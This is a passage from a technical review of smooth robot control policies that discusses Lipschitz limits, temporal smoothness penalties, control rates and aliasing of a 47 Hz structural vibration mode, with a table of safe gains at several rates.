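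The most serious difficulty is that a Lipschitz limit caps a plain network's response equally at every frequency. A balancing robot must push back harder than gravity pulls it over, so its response to a slow lean can't be arbitrarily weak. If that minimum response is stronger than the 47 Hz mode can receive without being excited, no Lipschitz constant works for both. This may be why Shin and colleagues' humanoid failed to learn with a coefficient of 0.1, though they suggest that the limit hindered exploration. An anti-aliasing filter solves the problem by weakening the vibration before the policy reads it, so that the policy can respond strongly to slow motion and weakly to the mode.

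Even a perfect sensitivity limit doesn't prevent forced vibration. In the linear policy above, the offset k_t and the reference angle â_t don't depend on the state, so they don't appear in the Jacobian. A reference motion that repeats three times per second would excite the example joint even if K_t were zero.

That linear form is easier to check, however, because for a fixed motion an engineer can compute every matrix K_t in advance, convert it to physical units and compare it with the robot's measured response. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies* ran such precomputed matrices on a Spot quadruped with an arm, and the robot kept walking while the arm moved quickly. The paper shows this in a video but doesn't report a stability analysis.

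A temporal penalty gives no comparable bound, but it does reduce sensitivity somewhat. Ahn and colleagues show that if two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls the actions in both towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other. They prove that the average squared difference between two such actions is at most twice the temporal penalty.

The argument covers only states that can lead to the same next state in training. A structural vibration can change the readings in ways a rigid simulator never does, such as producing a velocity 16 times too large for the change in angle. The penalty may leave the policy sensitive to such changes. Ahn and colleagues' own noise tests give some evidence of these limits. With one learning algorithm on a simulated walker, CATS was smoother than CAPS at low noise, but CAPS, which penalises sensitivity explicitly, was smoother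 once the noise reached 30% of each reading's normal variation.

Lower sensitivity also makes a robot yield more when something pushes it, which is a drawback if the robot must hold its position. Bronars and colleagues used this effect deliberately, combining a penalty on action changes with a more tolerant reward for holding position. The resulting policy gave way smoothly to pushes even though the joint's own control loop was stiff.

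### Choosing a control rate

Lowering the control rate is the simplest way to slow a policy's reactions. Gangapurwala, Campanaro and Havoutis (2023) did this for legged robots in *Learning Low-Frequency Motion Control for Robust and Dynamic Robot Locomotion*. According to Bronars and colleagues, the low-rate policies were less sensitive to actuator dynamics and transferred to the real robot without randomised dynamics in training. This agrees with their own finding that jitter fell at lower rates on their Franka arm.

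Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space*, seem to have found the opposite. When they replayed recorded demonstrations on an arm at 15 targets per second, the arm sped up and slowed down for every target, but at 60 per second it moved continuously. One type of policy took 41 seconds to draw a line on a whiteboard at the low rate and 18 seconds at the high rate.

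The two findings are compatible because "rate" means different things in them. The locomotion policies take in new observations before every command, so they react more often at a higher rate. Wang and colleagues' policies produce a chunk, a sequence of future targets, from one set of observations. Raising the rate of these targets makes the steps smaller and the path smoother, but it doesn't make the policy react any sooner.

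The low-level controllers also differ. Wang and colleagues' arm stops at each widely spaced target, while a legged robot's PD loop pulls the joint towards the target like a spring, and the target can change before the joint reaches it. At a constant average speed, stopping 15 times per second adds motion at 15 Hz and its multiples, including 45 Hz, where the example joint amplifies a push by a factor of about 12. At 60 targets per second, the lowest such frequency is 60 Hz, where the factor is 1.6.

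High rates are still harder to learn. Of the three types of policy that Wang and colleagues trained directly on 60 Hz data, only one remained smooth. The other two became jerkier. This was partly because one of them rounds its actions to fixed levels, and the rounding errors are large compared with the small steps between actions at 60 Hz.

They solved this by having the policy predict a compressed version of the motion with a quarter as many time steps, in effect planning at 15 Hz. A separate network then expands this to the 60 targets per second that the arm receives. For the worst-affected policy, this cut the jerk in the whiteboard task from 5.2 to 0.6 and raised the success rate from 74% to 100%.

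A low rate also has drawbacks. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) compares policies that make a decision every 32 milliseconds with policies that make one every 128 milliseconds. At the higher rate, each bad decision does less harm, but the policy makes more decisions, so it is harder to learn which ones led to the reward. Most of the controllers performed clearly worse at the lower rate. The paper's own method, in which each decision shapes a stretch of trajectory instead of a single held command, performed only slightly worse.

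None of these studies considered a structural mode when choosing the rate. The table accounts for one in the example joint, again treating the command as a direct push. The last column gives the largest gain that the small-gain condition allows, in the same units as before.

| Control rate | Image of a 3 Hz command nearest the mode | Vibration from that image (× static deflection) | Apparent frequency of the 47 Hz vibration | Largest safe gain |
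| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 Hz | 47 Hz | 3.1 | 3 Hz | 0.3 |
| 35 Hz | 38 Hz | 0.2 | 12 Hz | 0.1 |
| 50 Hz | 47 Hz | 3.2 | 3 Hz | 0.3 |
| 100 Hz | 97 Hz | 0.01 | 47 Hz | 0.03 |

Halving the rate from 50 to 25 Hz doesn't help, because 47 Hz is 3 Hz below twice 25 Hz and so still aliases to 3 Hz. Rates of 35 Hz and 100 Hz both nearly eliminate the forced vibration, but they make instability easier to trigger. At a 50 Hz rate, the hold passes very little of the policy's output at 47 Hz, which weakens the feedback through the mode. At 100 Hz it passes 67%, so the policy can be only a tenth as sensitive as at 50 Hz before the loop becomes unstable.

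This tradeoff may be one reason several real robots shook more at higher control rates, although nobody measured a mode on them. The tradeoff also means that an engineer who raises the rate to avoid an image should lower the policy's sensitivity or filter its readings at the same time.

Smoothness penalties also need adjusting when the control rate changes, because they measure change per decision. At 100 Hz, a 3 Hz command changes half as much between decisions as at 50 Hz, so the squared penalty is a quarter as large at each decision and half as large per second. Unless the penalty's weight rises with the rate, training penalizes the faster policy less for the same motion.
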